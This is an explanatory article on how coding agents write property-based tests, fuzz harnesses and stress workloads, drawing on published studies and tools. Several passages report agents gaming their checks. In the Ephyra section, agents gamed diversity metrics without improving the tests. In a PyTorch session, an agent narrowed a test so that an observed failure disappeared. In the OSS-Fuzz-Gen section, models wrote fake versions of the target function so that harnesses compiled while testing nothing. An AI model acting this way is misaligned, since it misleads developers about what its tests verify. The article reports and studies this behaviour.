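# Coding agents as writers of property-based tests, fuzz harnesses and stress workloads: methods and bug-finding evidence

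## What are property-based tests, fuzz harnesses and stress workloads?

Property-based testing, fuzzing and stress testing all test software with machine-generated inputs instead of the few a programmer would think to try. A property-based test checks whether a general statement about the code, such as "decoding an encoded value returns the original value", holds for many generated inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of generated or mutated inputs and mostly watches for crashes; a fuzz harness is the code that connects the fuzzer to the program. A stress workload is a client program that sends many operations at once to a running system, such as a database server, often while another tool kills the system's processes or cuts its network. These methods are older than language models and take skill to set up. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files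 and run commands in a loop until they judge a task done, can now do that setup.

### A sorting function with a bug in it

Most everyday tests are example-based. The programmer picks an input, works out the right answer and writes both down. For example, sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. The Python function below adapts an illustration from *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents write property-based tests. The function is a quicksort that takes the first element as the pivot, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts each side the same way.

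```python
def quicksort(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    pivot, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

An element equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger, so the function loses it. The example test passes all the same, and so does every other example without a repeated number. A property-based test of the same function looks like this:

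```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(items):
    result = quicksort(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis, the main Python library for property-based testing, generate lists of integers and run the test once on each. The first assertion requires the output to be in order. The second requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. This second assertion fails as soon as Hypothesis generates a list with a duplicate.

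The first assertion alone would never fail, because the faulty function always returns sorted output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own sorting test in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. It is easy to write a property that is true but too weak. The test that introduces the method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, also checks only order, so this quicksort would pass it.

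Suppose the first failing list is [14, −3, 7, 14, 250, −3], for which the function returns four numbers instead of six. The bug can be hard to spot in a list like this, so Hypothesis shrinks the input. It tries shorter lists and smaller numbers, keeps a change whenever the test still fails, and stops when no change it tries gives a smaller failing input. The shortest list that fails here has two equal elements, so the search should end at [0, 0], which makes it easier to see that the function drops duplicates.

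In the older design for shrinking inputs, the user supplies a function that proposes smaller values, which may break rules that the original input obeyed. The Hypothesis library instead shrinks the random choices that went into the generator and runs the generator again, so a shrunk input still obeys every rule built into the generator. However, the older design can often reach substantially smaller inputs, according to *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026).

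### Generators and oracles

A property-based test has two working parts. The generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy, is the code that draws the inputs. The oracle is the part that decides whether the program behaved correctly on each of them. In the notation of Naziri and colleagues, a program f accepts those inputs x that satisfy a precondition pre(x), and the test approximates the claim

for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

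by checking P on a sample, since there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. A mistake in either part can produce a false alarm. If the generator draws an input that violates the precondition, the program may fail on it quite legitimately. If the oracle checks a P that the software never promised, the failure means nothing either.

Writers on testing sort oracles into families, and the following five cover most of what agents write.

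| Family | What the oracle checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One result against a stated condition | A sorted list is in order and has the same elements as the input |
| Differential | The result against an independent implementation | An average computed by the deep learning library JAX equals the one computed by the numerical library NumPy |
| Metamorphic | Two runs whose inputs differ in a known way | A job scheduled "@weekly" runs at the same times as one scheduled "0 0 * * 0" |
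| Round trip | An operation followed by its inverse | Writing a value as JSON and reading it back returns the value |
| Does not crash | Only that the program survives | A compiler given any valid program does not abort |

Researchers classify some tests differently. For example, a test may include a small model of the program and compare the program's results with the model's. Naziri and colleagues call this a contract test, because the test itself computes the expected answer. Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024), who interviewed users at the trading firm Jane Street for *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, call it a differential test. Percentages from studies with different labels are therefore hard to compare.

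The families also differ in which bugs they miss. A "does not crash" check is easy to write because it requires no knowledge of the right answer, but it misses every wrong result that a program returns without crashing. A round-trip test misses errors that both directions share. For example, one agent-written test in the trials of Jing and colleagues checked a calendar library's output by reading it back with the same faulty parser that had produced the value. Differential and metamorphic oracles don't require the author to predict an answer, but differential oracles need a second implementation, and metamorphic oracles need a relation that should hold between runs.

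### The chance of hitting a bug

A correct oracle is of no use until the generator draws an input that triggers the bug. If a share p of the generator's inputs trigger it, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

since (1 − p)^n is the chance of missing every time. For n = 200, a bug that 1% of inputs trigger turns up with a probability of about 87%. At 0.1% the probability is 18%. It would take some 3,000 inputs to bring the rarer bug up to 95%.

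Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, according to its *Configuring test settings*, and at 100 the two probabilities fall to 63% and 10%. Jing and colleagues set 200 in their benchmark and wrongly describe that as the default. The formula only approximates a real run because, according to the Hypothesis documentation, the library stops early when it has exhausted the possible inputs (a test on the integers 0 to 19 runs 20 times) and sometimes retries. The default suits tests that developers run all day. For a one-off search, an older copy of the documentation describes tens of thousands of inputs as reasonable and mentions new bugs in the algebra library SymPy that appeared only after several million.

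Running more inputs raises the odds of finding a bug, but improving the generator often takes less work. When p is small, making it ten times larger helps about as much as running ten times as many inputs. In the quicksort example, p is the share of lists that contain a duplicate. A generator that draws ten numbers uniformly from 0 to 9 produces a duplicate 99.96% of the time, while one that draws them uniformly from all 64-bit integers practically never does, even though the property and the bug are the same.

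Invalid inputs make this harder. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the paper that introduced property-based testing, describes testing a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The first version drew random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. It passed 100 tests, but longer random lists are seldom in order, so 49 of the lists were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had two or more. Claessen and Hughes fixed this with a custom generator that builds sorted lists directly.

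Discarding can also remove every input that triggers the bug, in which case p is zero and more tries don't help. In one of Jing and colleagues' trials, an agent told Hypothesis to skip all cases where two values were equal, but equal values were what triggered the bug. Of the failures they sampled from agents told to write property-based tests, 62% occurred because the generator either filtered out the triggering inputs or had a range that didn't include them. The generator therefore matters as much as the property, and a weak generator is harder to notice because the test passes.

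Many bugs take only a few inputs to find. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults (mutations) in 40 projects and varied the number of inputs. Of the mutations the tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs. That figure excludes mutations the tests never found, so it is a poor guide to the rare bugs in mature software, where the common ones are mostly gone.

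### Fuzz harnesses

A harness is the code that starts a program or calls a library and feeds it inputs. A property-based test of a Python function hardly needs one, since the test can call the function directly. Testing a database requires a harness to start the server and send the query, and testing a compiler requires one to write the source file and run the compiler on it.

In fuzzing, the engineer mostly writes the harness. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer for C and C++ libraries, repeatedly calls one function, the harness, with an array of bytes. The function then "does something interesting" with the bytes, in the words of the LLVM documentation, through the library under test. For an image library, it might pass the bytes to the decoder as if they were a file.

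A coverage-guided fuzzer generates the bytes through a feedback loop. Coverage is the share of a program's code, counted in lines or branches, that a set of inputs has executed. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, mutates one at random, runs the program on it and records which branches execute. If the mutated input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for further mutation. This process can turn random bytes into inputs that get deep into a parser, without anyone writing a generator for the format. Coverage is useful for guiding the search but is a doubtful measure of success, because a faulty line can run without the values that make it go wrong. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, scores them by the planted bugs they find because higher coverage does not always mean better bug finding.

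The usual oracle is "does not crash", and sanitizers make it stricter. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program to catch illegal operations as they happen. A C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer will often keep running. With a memory sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer switched on, it stops at the faulty read and reports the error, and the fuzzer records a crash. The fuzzer also records a crash when the harness itself misuses the library, for instance by passing a wrong length, but that crash is a false alarm.

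Fuzzing and property-based testing overlap. A fuzz harness can contain assertions about results, and HypoFuzz adds coverage guidance to Hypothesis tests. In practice, according to Goldstein and colleagues, engineers use fuzzers on whole systems to find crashes and memory errors, and property-based tests on smaller modules to find logic errors. The Jane Street developers allowed a property-based test between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds to run, and a fuzzer hours or days.

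### Stress workloads

Some bugs depend on timing as much as on input. Suppose many clients transfer money between accounts in a database, and each transfer is one transaction. Two transfers from the same account both read its balance as 100. One withdraws 10 and writes 90, then the other withdraws 5 and overwrites the 90 with 95. The recipients have received 15 but the account has lost only 5, so the bank's total has grown by 10. Each transfer is correct when it runs alone. A stress workload runs many operations at once and then checks a property of the whole database, in this case that the total has not changed.

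Fault injection causes failures on purpose. A tool kills the server halfway through a write, drops messages between machines or makes the disk return an error, and the workload then checks whether every transaction the server had confirmed is still there. The code that handles such events rarely runs in normal use, so ordinary tests provide little evidence that it works.

A failure may not recur, because the operating system interleaves the clients differently on each run. The same workload can fail once and then pass a thousand times. This makes the bug hard to diagnose and prevents shrinking, which relies on rerunning the test and getting the same result. Deterministic replay makes such failures reproducible. One form records every event whose outcome could vary and plays the recording back. Another runs the system on a simulated clock, scheduler and network, all driven by a single random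 seed, so that the same seed reproduces the same failure. Both take considerable engineering, and many systems have neither. Jing and colleagues excluded bugs of this kind from their benchmark, which includes only faults that a given input or sequence of calls triggers every time, so its scores provide no evidence about stress workloads.

### Why such tests stayed rare

QuickCheck, the library that Claessen and Hughes wrote for Haskell, was about 300 lines long. Programmers have since written similar libraries for most major languages, including Hypothesis for Python. Ravi and Coblenz found that the average property-based test catches about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test, although they compared the tests one for one and not by the time spent writing them. However, *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of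 more than 30,000 Python developers in which 4% named Hypothesis among the testing tools they use and 53% named pytest, the standard tool for example-based tests.

Lack of expertise seems to be a bigger obstacle than lack of awareness. Most of the 30 people interviewed at Jane Street were experienced with the method, yet 16 said that writing specifications slowed them down, and one said the most common failure was "not knowing what properties to test". Several developers also called writing generators tedious or high-effort. Python programmers at large have trouble generating data too, which is the subject of 37% of the 213 Stack Overflow questions that de Oliveira and colleagues studied.

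Before language models, attempts to automate this work relied on templates. Hypothesis includes one such tool, Ghostwriter, which produces a test from a function's signature and a chosen pattern such as a round trip. De Oliveira and colleagues tried it on 203 developer-written tests, all from categories it should in principle support. It could generate 37 of them outright and 61 with manual adaptation, but it could not generate the other 105.

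## How is a coding agent directed to write property-based tests?

Developers direct a coding agent mostly through a few pages of plain-English instructions, which the agent reads before it starts. The instructions cover where to look for properties, which inputs to generate and what to do when a test fails. Most of them are meant to prevent particular mistakes, many of which had already appeared in an earlier method that used a language model without an agent.

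### Documentation in, tests out

Vikram, Lemieux and Padhye (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, gave a model the documentation of one Python function and asked it for tests. Their method is now called Proptest-AI. Its better variant uses two prompts in one conversation. The model answers the first by listing up to five properties of the function's output in English, and the second by writing a Hypothesis test suite for them. The model never runs the tests, so it gets no feedback on whether they work.

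In a 2024 revision of the paper, Vikram and his coauthors tried this on 40 functions from ten libraries, with three models and five attempts per function. GPT-4 did best. Of the 733 tests it wrote with two prompts, just under 42% ran 1,000 times without an error or a failed assertion. With a single prompt, only 25% did, probably because the model then packed several properties into one long test.

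Many of the faulty tests contained mistakes that one run would expose. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a test that required the output of NumPy's `cumsum`, which computes running totals, to always have the same shape as the input. According to the documentation, the shapes match only if the caller chooses an axis or the input has one dimension. By default, `cumsum` flattens its input to one dimension, so the test fails on a 1×1 array.

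The 42% is a poor guide to bug-finding, though, because a test that found a real bug would have counted against the model. Vikram and colleagues counted a test as wrong if its assertion ever failed. They assumed that a wrong property is more likely than a bug in the library, an assumption they call weak.

They also measured how many documented properties the tests checked. GPT-4 extracted five properties for each function, 200 in all, and wrote faulty versions of the function that violated them. A property counted as covered if some test passed on the real function and failed on one of its faulty versions. The best configuration covered 20.5%. However, some of the 200 properties may be wrong. One published example is that the output of `cumsum` never decreases, but a running total decreases whenever a negative number is added.

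### The Agentic-PBT prompt

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the same job to a coding agent. Their tool, Agentic-PBT, is a prompt of about 290 lines for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It takes one argument, the target, such as `numpy.linalg`. The agent copies six steps into a to-do list and ticks them off, so that it doesn't skip any:

1. The agent works out whether the target is a module, a file or a function. If the user names no target, it explores the whole codebase.
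2. It reads the target's source code, function signatures and docstrings (the documentation inside the code). Some Python modules only pass on functions from private files, so it follows the imports to the real implementation.
3. It proposes properties, with a list of patterns such as round trips and metamorphic relations as a guide, and reads the code that calls the target to learn which inputs are valid. If it finds no property worth testing, it stops.
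4. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
5. It runs the tests and triages the results. For a failure, it checks whether the same input fails every time, whether a real user might supply that input, whether the code claims the property and whether the fault would matter to users. After a false alarm it returns to step 4 and corrects the test, or to step 2 if it is unsure. For a pass, it checks that the test was worth running.
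6. It writes a report on each failure it still believes in, with the failing test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the problem and, if the fix is easy, a patch.

A run takes roughly 110 turns. In the first large trial, reviewers judged 56% of the sampled reports to be real bugs. Maaz and colleagues prioritized reducing false alarms because, in their experience, developers get little use from a tool that is often wrong. Most of the rules below follow from this priority.

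### What each rule prevents

The agent is allowed to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code in a docstring, in a comment or through the way other code uses it. Without this rule, a model can easily produce plausible mathematical properties that the code's author never promised. The agent seems to follow the rule. Naziri and colleagues traced the properties in a sample of 500 agent-written tests and found that about 78% came from documentation, 14% from code and under 1% from general knowledge alone. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the tests, and a second model agreed with it on the source in only 75% of the tests that both labelled.

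What counts as a claim is open to interpretation. The agent found a real bug by testing whether NumPy's `wald` function, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, ever returns a negative number. According to the developers of Hypothesis, the agent knew from background knowledge that these numbers must be positive. The documentation names the distribution, which seems enough to count as a claim.

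The same kind of reasoning failed on dateutil's `easter` function. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday. But the function can calculate the date in the Julian calendar, and Python treats the result as a Gregorian date, which need not be a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this behavior was intended.

Code is a riskier source of properties than documentation, because a property inferred from faulty code may describe the fault. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) derives its properties from specifications instead. It contrasts this approach with a tool by Tufano and colleagues, in which an agent writes a function's preconditions and postconditions before generating tests but infers them from the code.

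Reading a function's callers prevents false alarms from invalid inputs. Suppose an internal function crashes on an empty list, but every function that calls it checks for empty lists first. The crash can't happen in practice, but the docstring might not mention the restriction. Callers can also reveal inputs that the agent would have missed. For example, if they pass data in two formats, the generator should produce both.

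A generator is sound if it draws only valid inputs, and complete if it can draw all of them. Maaz and colleagues tell the agent to choose soundness when the two conflict, adding that "90% is good enough". This reduces false alarms, but the omitted inputs may include those that trigger the bug, and overly narrow generators were the main cause of failure in the PBT-Bench sample.

The prompt therefore also forbids needless limits, such as a maximum list length that the code doesn't require. The Hypothesis developers saw models add such limits even when explicitly told not to. The prompt's examples may contribute to this. Its quick reference to Hypothesis illustrates positive numbers with a range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁶, and a published test of `wald` uses exactly that range, although the function's documentation sets no upper limit. The limit didn't prevent the test from finding the bug.

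Finally, the agent has to check that a passing test is meaningful. In one run, the agent reviewed a passing test and noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in a try-catch block. Such a block catches errors, including failed assertions, so the test could never fail. When the agent removed the block, the test failed and revealed a bug.

This check doesn't always work. The published report on `easter` contains a test with the same flaw, because its assertions sit inside a block that catches and ignores every exception. The report gives the year 2480 as the failing input, but the test as printed would pass for every year. Maaz and colleagues also include a weak property, `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, as an example in the prompt. Sets don't keep duplicates, so the faulty quicksort that drops them would satisfy this property.

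How well the agent reviews its own tests also depends on the model. Maaz and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were clearly better at this than Sonnet 4.

### Testing programs that aren't Python libraries

Databases and compilers need a harness, and their inputs are text in the program's own language. Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on ten programs in five domains to see whether it could test such software. They changed only the 32 lines of the prompt that cover finding and reading the target.

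Two of the domains, deep learning libraries and the engines that serve language models, needed no harness because tests can call them from Python. For the other three, the researchers wrote one harness per domain, each in about 30 minutes with a language model's help:

| Domain | Programs | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | Starts a server and sends queries |
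| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | Runs a command or starts the login server |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | Compiles a program and runs it |

The harnesses only run the program and return its output. The agent writes every property, generator and oracle. The three harnesses total 511 lines, under 2% of the test code the agent wrote for those six programs.

The researchers gave the agent one documented feature at a time, such as an SQL function or a configuration option. In the tool comparison, each session lasted up to 15 minutes and cost about $2.20 with Claude Opus 5. In the bug hunt, they also ran the saved tests for an hour per feature after the agent had finished, which was cheap because it didn't use a model.

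The inputs are harder to generate than Python values. A C program must avoid undefined behaviour, because the language standard then allows any result and a wrong output isn't evidence of a bug. To test how Clang rounds memory addresses, the agent therefore generated only alignments that are powers of two, as the manual requires. The oracle can also take work to write. To check when the job scheduler cronie would run a job, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in the manual.

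Some properties are hard to check because the program doesn't expose the relevant behaviour. For example, the cronie manual specifies which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it classified a line. The agent worked around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test writes 1,000 settings and then adds the line in question. If cronie gives an error, it read the line as a setting; otherwise, it read the line as a job. The manual's rule doesn't suggest this method, so the agent had to draw on other knowledge.

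### The `nth_value` test

One of the PostgreSQL tests shows how the parts fit together. A SQL query can compute a value for each row from a range of nearby rows called a window frame. The frame `ROWS BETWEEN 1 PRECEDING AND CURRENT ROW`, for example, contains the current row and the one before it. The function `nth_value(v, n)` returns the value of column `v` in the nth row of the frame, or NULL (SQL's marker for a missing value) if the frame has fewer than `n` rows.

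A frame can start or end at one of five kinds of boundary, which the PostgreSQL manual lists in order:

1. `UNBOUNDED PRECEDING` (the first row)
2. `PRECEDING` with a number of rows
3. `CURRENT ROW`
4. `FOLLOWING` with a number of rows
5. `UNBOUNDED FOLLOWING` (the last row)

A frame's end may not come earlier in this list than its start. A frame also can't start with the last kind of boundary or end with the first. If a generator chose the two boundaries independently, 12 of the 25 combinations would be illegal, so the agent wrote a custom generator that picks the start and then accepts only an end allowed with it.

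The generator also chooses an `EXCLUDE` option, which removes certain rows from the frame. `EXCLUDE TIES` removes the rows that have the same sort key as the current row, but keeps the current row itself. This option has an effect only if the table contains ties, which are common because the agent drew sort keys from five numbers and NULL, in tables of up to nine rows.

The oracle compares `nth_value` with another PostgreSQL function, `array_agg`, which returns all the values in a frame as a list. Slightly simplified, the test looks like this:

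```python
@given(rows=tables, frame=frames(), order=orderings, n=st.integers(1, 6))
def test_nth_value(rows, frame, order, n):
    result = query_both_functions(rows, frame, order, n)
    assume(result.ok)
    for nth, values in result.rows:
        values = values or []
        assert nth == (values[n - 1] if n <= len(values) else None)
```

One query runs both functions over the same frame. The `assume` line discards the input if PostgreSQL rejects the query. For each returned row, the test checks that `nth_value` equals the nth element of the list.

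The test fails for n = 1 on a table of three rows, with the frame `ROWS BETWEEN 1 FOLLOWING AND UNBOUNDED FOLLOWING EXCLUDE TIES`. This frame covers everything after the current row except ties:

| Row | Sort key | Value | Rows left in its frame | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | NULL | C | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | C | 0 |
| C | NULL | 0 | None | NULL |

Rows B and C come after row A, but B has the same sort key as A, so the option removes it. That leaves C, whose value is 0. `array_agg` correctly returns a list containing 0, but `nth_value` returns NULL.

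The test discards rejected queries, so it would miss a server that wrongly rejects a valid one. It would also miss an error in any code that the two functions share.

### Does running the tests help?

Naziri and colleagues also ran Proptest-AI on the same features with the same model, which gives some idea of what the agent's extra work achieves. At about the same cost, Proptest-AI wrote 6,853 tests, nearly three times Agentic-PBT's 2,352. Agentic-PBT's tests still covered more code in seven of the ten programs, while Proptest-AI's covered 5% to 9% more in the other three, GCC, Clang and cronie.

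The researchers then reviewed 30 failures from each tool. Nine of Agentic-PBT's failures and four of Proptest-AI's were real faults, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. The agent could also read the source code, while Proptest-AI received only the documentation and a description of the harness. The comparison therefore favours the agent overall but doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from running and revising tests.

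Revision can weaken a test. In a session on PyTorch's `ifftshift` function, the agent reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange, then changed the test so that it no longer generated such calls. Someone who kept only the final test would not learn of the failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude.

### Published instructions

Developers can install ready-made instructions for writing property-based tests. In November 2025 the Hypothesis developers released `/hypothesis`, a command for Claude Code that they extracted from the Agentic-PBT project. The agent looks for candidate properties, studies how the codebase calls the code under test, writes the tests, then runs them and examines any failures. The command differs from Agentic-PBT mainly in that it adds tests to the developer's test suite instead of producing bug reports.

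Other instructions come as skills, which are files that an agent opens when a task seems to call for them. One accompanies Hegel, a family of libraries meant to bring testing of Hypothesis's quality to every language. Hegel comes from the company Antithesis, where Hypothesis's creator now works. The skill, whose text appears on skills.sh's *Hegel* page, requires evidence for each property, as Agentic-PBT does, but its advice on generators is different. The agent should start with no bounds, and when a test fails on an extreme value, it should assume the bug is real unless it has strong evidence otherwise.

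The two approaches suit different situations. Agentic-PBT was built to search other people's software, where each false alarm wastes a maintainer's time. An agent with the Hegel skill usually works for the developer who owns the code, and it can ask that developer when in doubt. It can therefore use broad generators with less risk of wasting people's time, and these generators reach inputs that the cautious rule would exclude.

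The Hegel skill also gives more specific advice on where bugs tend to be. It lists the patterns that have found the most real bugs first, starting with model tests, which apply the same random operations to a data structure and a simple reference version and compare the two after every step. According to the skill, some faults in tree structures appear only with 50 to 200 elements or more, so an agent with a slow test should reduce the number of inputs, not their size.

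The skill also lists properties that look universal but aren't. For example, reversing a text twice doesn't always restore it if the function treats a carriage return followed by a line feed as one character, as Unicode does. If the text contains a line feed followed by a carriage return, the first reversal swaps them into the order that counts as one character, and the second reversal keeps them in that order.

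Trail of Bits' *Property-Based Testing*, a skill from a security company, focuses more on avoiding two kinds of test that check little or nothing. A tautology recomputes the result the same way as the code, so it repeats the code's mistakes. A vacuous test discards nearly all of its inputs, so it passes after checking almost nothing. The agent should assert the strongest property it can support, and the skill ranks "does not crash" as the weakest. Hegel's skill, however, lists crash tests for parsers among its most valuable patterns. If the code has no suitable property, Trail of Bits tells the agent to consider whether a small refactoring would expose one and, if not, to write ordinary example tests.

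There is some evidence on whether agents follow such advice, but it comes from agents testing code they had just written. In *agentic testing* (September 2026), Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the compression format Zstd under 30 sets of instructions, with 160 runs of each. Giving the agent the Hegel skill as well as the Hegel library raised costs by 26% or 41%, depending on the effort setting, and didn't improve the code. Most of the additional tests were crash checks and round trips in places where bugs were unlikely.

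Agents opened the Trail of Bits skill in only 108 of the 160 runs. The skill required them to get the user's approval before adding a testing library, which makes sense in a conversation, but these runs had no user present, so the agents that opened it never added one. Luu got the highest score with a short five-point skill, with instructions to identify the areas where subtle bugs were likely and generate structured inputs for them. Agents ignored parts of that skill too, and Luu cautions against reading much into the ranking.

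### Ephyra: checking the generator by machine

Another approach relies less on instructions and has a program check the agent's work. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a Rust testing library that does this for generators. The developer or agent first writes a validity predicate, a function that returns true if an input is valid. For a generator of SQLite database files, the predicate can run SQLite's own integrity check. The agent then writes the generator, a shrinker and a mutator, which makes small changes to existing inputs.

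The command `ephyra check` tries the generator on 10,000 inputs by default and verifies five things for each:

- The input satisfies the predicate.
- The first 64 simpler versions that the shrinker proposes also satisfy it, and each differs from the original.
- Repeated shrinking keeps the input valid, never returns to an earlier value and finishes within 1,000 steps.
- Four mutated versions are valid.
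- Every diversity metric, described below, is a finite number.

If a check fails, the agent repairs the component and tries again. The checks turn the instruction to write sound generators into a test that the generator must pass. The shrinking checks guard against the invalid inputs that hand-written shrinkers can produce.

The predicate limits which bugs the test can find. In one example, Ephyra tests the web address parser ada-url. The predicate accepts an address if ada-url parses it and returns it unchanged, and the test then checks that a reference parser does the same. This can reveal addresses that ada-url wrongly leaves unchanged, but not those it wrongly alters, because the predicate excludes them.

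Ephyra also measures how diverse the inputs are, because a generator that kept producing the same few valid inputs could pass a check for validity alone. For web addresses, the metrics include the length and whether the address contains a query (the part after a question mark). The agent improves the generator step by step, measuring these metrics and the share of the program's code that the inputs reach after each change.

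Keles used Ephyra in two modes. In the open-loop mode, a person works interactively with a coding agent, which writes the predicates, generators and properties, tunes them and triages the failures. In the closed-loop mode, the program `ephyra-agent` directs the work instead of a person and patches the tests as it goes. The main closed-loop trial ran on five systems for about eight hours, with a budget of $100 per system. Three of the five were rewrites of established tools such as git, so the original could serve as the oracle. Of the $330 spent, $195 went on triage and $67 on setting up the tests.

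The two modes together found 349 bugs, but Keles doesn't credit Ephyra's design in particular. The same loop could be built around any property-based testing library, and Keles would expect similar results. Isolating the generator's effect would take an experiment that changes only the generator.

A crucial problem was that agents gamed the metrics, raising the number they were told to raise without making the tests better at finding bugs. For example, a generator could score well on the web address length metric by padding every address with the same letter. The padded addresses would be valid and pass all five checks. Keles regards designing metrics that resist gaming and detecting when gaming happens as open problems.

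## How do agents write fuzz harnesses, and why are many of the crashes false?

Coding agents can also write fuzz harnesses. A harness for a C or C++ library must follow rules that the compiler doesn't check. If it breaks one, the program may crash deep inside the library, and the crash looks just like a library bug.

### What a harness has to do

Before writing a harness, someone has to build the library with coverage tracking and sanitizers compiled in. These builds often fail, even for experienced maintainers. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, in which 91,240 of 968,922 builds failed.

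The harness turns the fuzzer's bytes into valid arguments, calls the library's functions in a legal order, handles any errors they return and frees the memory. The harness below, which follows an example by Lyu and colleagues, does this for the compression library zlib. It compresses data into the gzip format, whose header has room for optional extra data.

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
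    if (size < 8) return 0;
    z_stream stream = {0};
    gz_header header = {0};
    uint8_t out[4096];
    header.extra = (Bytef *)data;
    header.extra_len = 8;
    if (deflateInit2(&stream, 6, Z_DEFLATED, MAX_WBITS + 16,
                     8, Z_DEFAULT_STRATEGY) != Z_OK) return 0;
    deflateSetHeader(&stream, &header);
    stream.next_in = (Bytef *)data + 8;
    stream.avail_in = size - 8;
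    stream.next_out = out;
    stream.avail_out = sizeof out;
    deflate(&stream, Z_FINISH);
    deflateEnd(&stream);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness uses the fuzzer's first eight bytes as the extra data and compresses the rest. `deflateInit2` sets up the stream, and the added 16 selects the gzip format. `deflateSetHeader` attaches the header and must come before the first call to `deflate`, which compresses the data. `deflateEnd` frees the memory that zlib allocated.

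If the harness left out `deflateSetHeader`, it would still compile, run and call `deflate`, but no input could reach the code that writes the extra data. If it left out `deflateEnd`, the sanitizer would report a memory leak. If it freed the memory holding the header too early, `deflate` would read the freed memory and AddressSanitizer would report an error inside zlib, although the bug would be in the harness.

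### OSS-Fuzz-Gen and its successors

Engineers wrote the harnesses on OSS-Fuzz by hand until Google began to automate the work with OSS-Fuzz-Gen. This system gives a language model one function to test, with its definition, the header files it needs and examples of its use. It compiles the harness that the model writes, returns any errors for the model to fix, and then runs the harness briefly to see whether it works. OSS-Fuzz-Gen follows these steps in a set order, whereas a coding agent chooses its own order.

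Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports 26 vulnerabilities found with AI-generated or AI-enhanced harnesses, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL. According to SC Media, the new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. The count has hardly grown since then; the project page for Google's *oss-fuzz-gen* lists 30 bugs.

Other researchers have since tested the system with newer models. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), Sheng, Chen and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got working harnesses for 64 of 100 functions. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 mini and got working harnesses for about 55% of 243 functions, with three attempts at each.

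Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote their own fake version of the function they were supposed to test, so the harness compiled but tested nothing. DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed the usual checks when it had little information about the library, and in 23 of 70 when it also had header files and examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped doing it once it had the examples. Yang and colleagues' tool, HarnessAgent, rejects any harness that defines a function with the target's name.

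Letting an agent handle the whole process isn't enough to solve these problems. Yang and colleagues also tried Sherpa, which has OpenAI's coding agent Codex write, build and repair the harnesses. It produced working harnesses for only 9 of 85 functions, far fewer than the systems with fixed steps. The agent often couldn't repair build errors and sometimes reused an existing harness from the project instead of writing a new one.

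### FuzzAgent, stage by stage

FuzzAgent combines the two approaches. Its agents can freely read files, edit them and run commands, but they also have specialized tools for fuzzing, measuring coverage and debugging. The system checks the output of each stage before starting the next. It needs only the library's source code to start.

One agent works out how to build the library and writes a script that produces separate versions for fuzzing, running sanitizers and measuring coverage. If the build fails, the agent reads the error and tries again, searching the web if necessary. Two other agents look for seeds, which are sample files for the fuzzer to mutate, and dictionaries, which list keywords and other byte sequences that the input format uses. In five-hour runs, the seeds raised coverage by 20% and the dictionaries by 12% compared with having neither. The seeds did slightly better than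 the ones engineers had collected for OSS-Fuzz.

Another agent writes a harness, and the fuzzer runs it for up to an hour. The run ends early if the harness crashes or stops reaching new code. The system measures growth at each check as

R = (N_now − N_before) / N_before

where N is the number of code features reached so far, and it stops when R stays below 0.01% for a minute.

If there was no crash, the coverage agent decides what the next harness should reach. It starts with public functions that lead to a lot of unexecuted code. Once the harnesses call 90% of the public functions, or three rounds pass without progress, it turns to the largest block of code that no input has reached. It traces the calls backward from that block to a public function and looks for the condition that stops execution from reaching the block. In the zlib example, execution stops because no header is attached,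 and calling `deflateSetHeader` fixes this.

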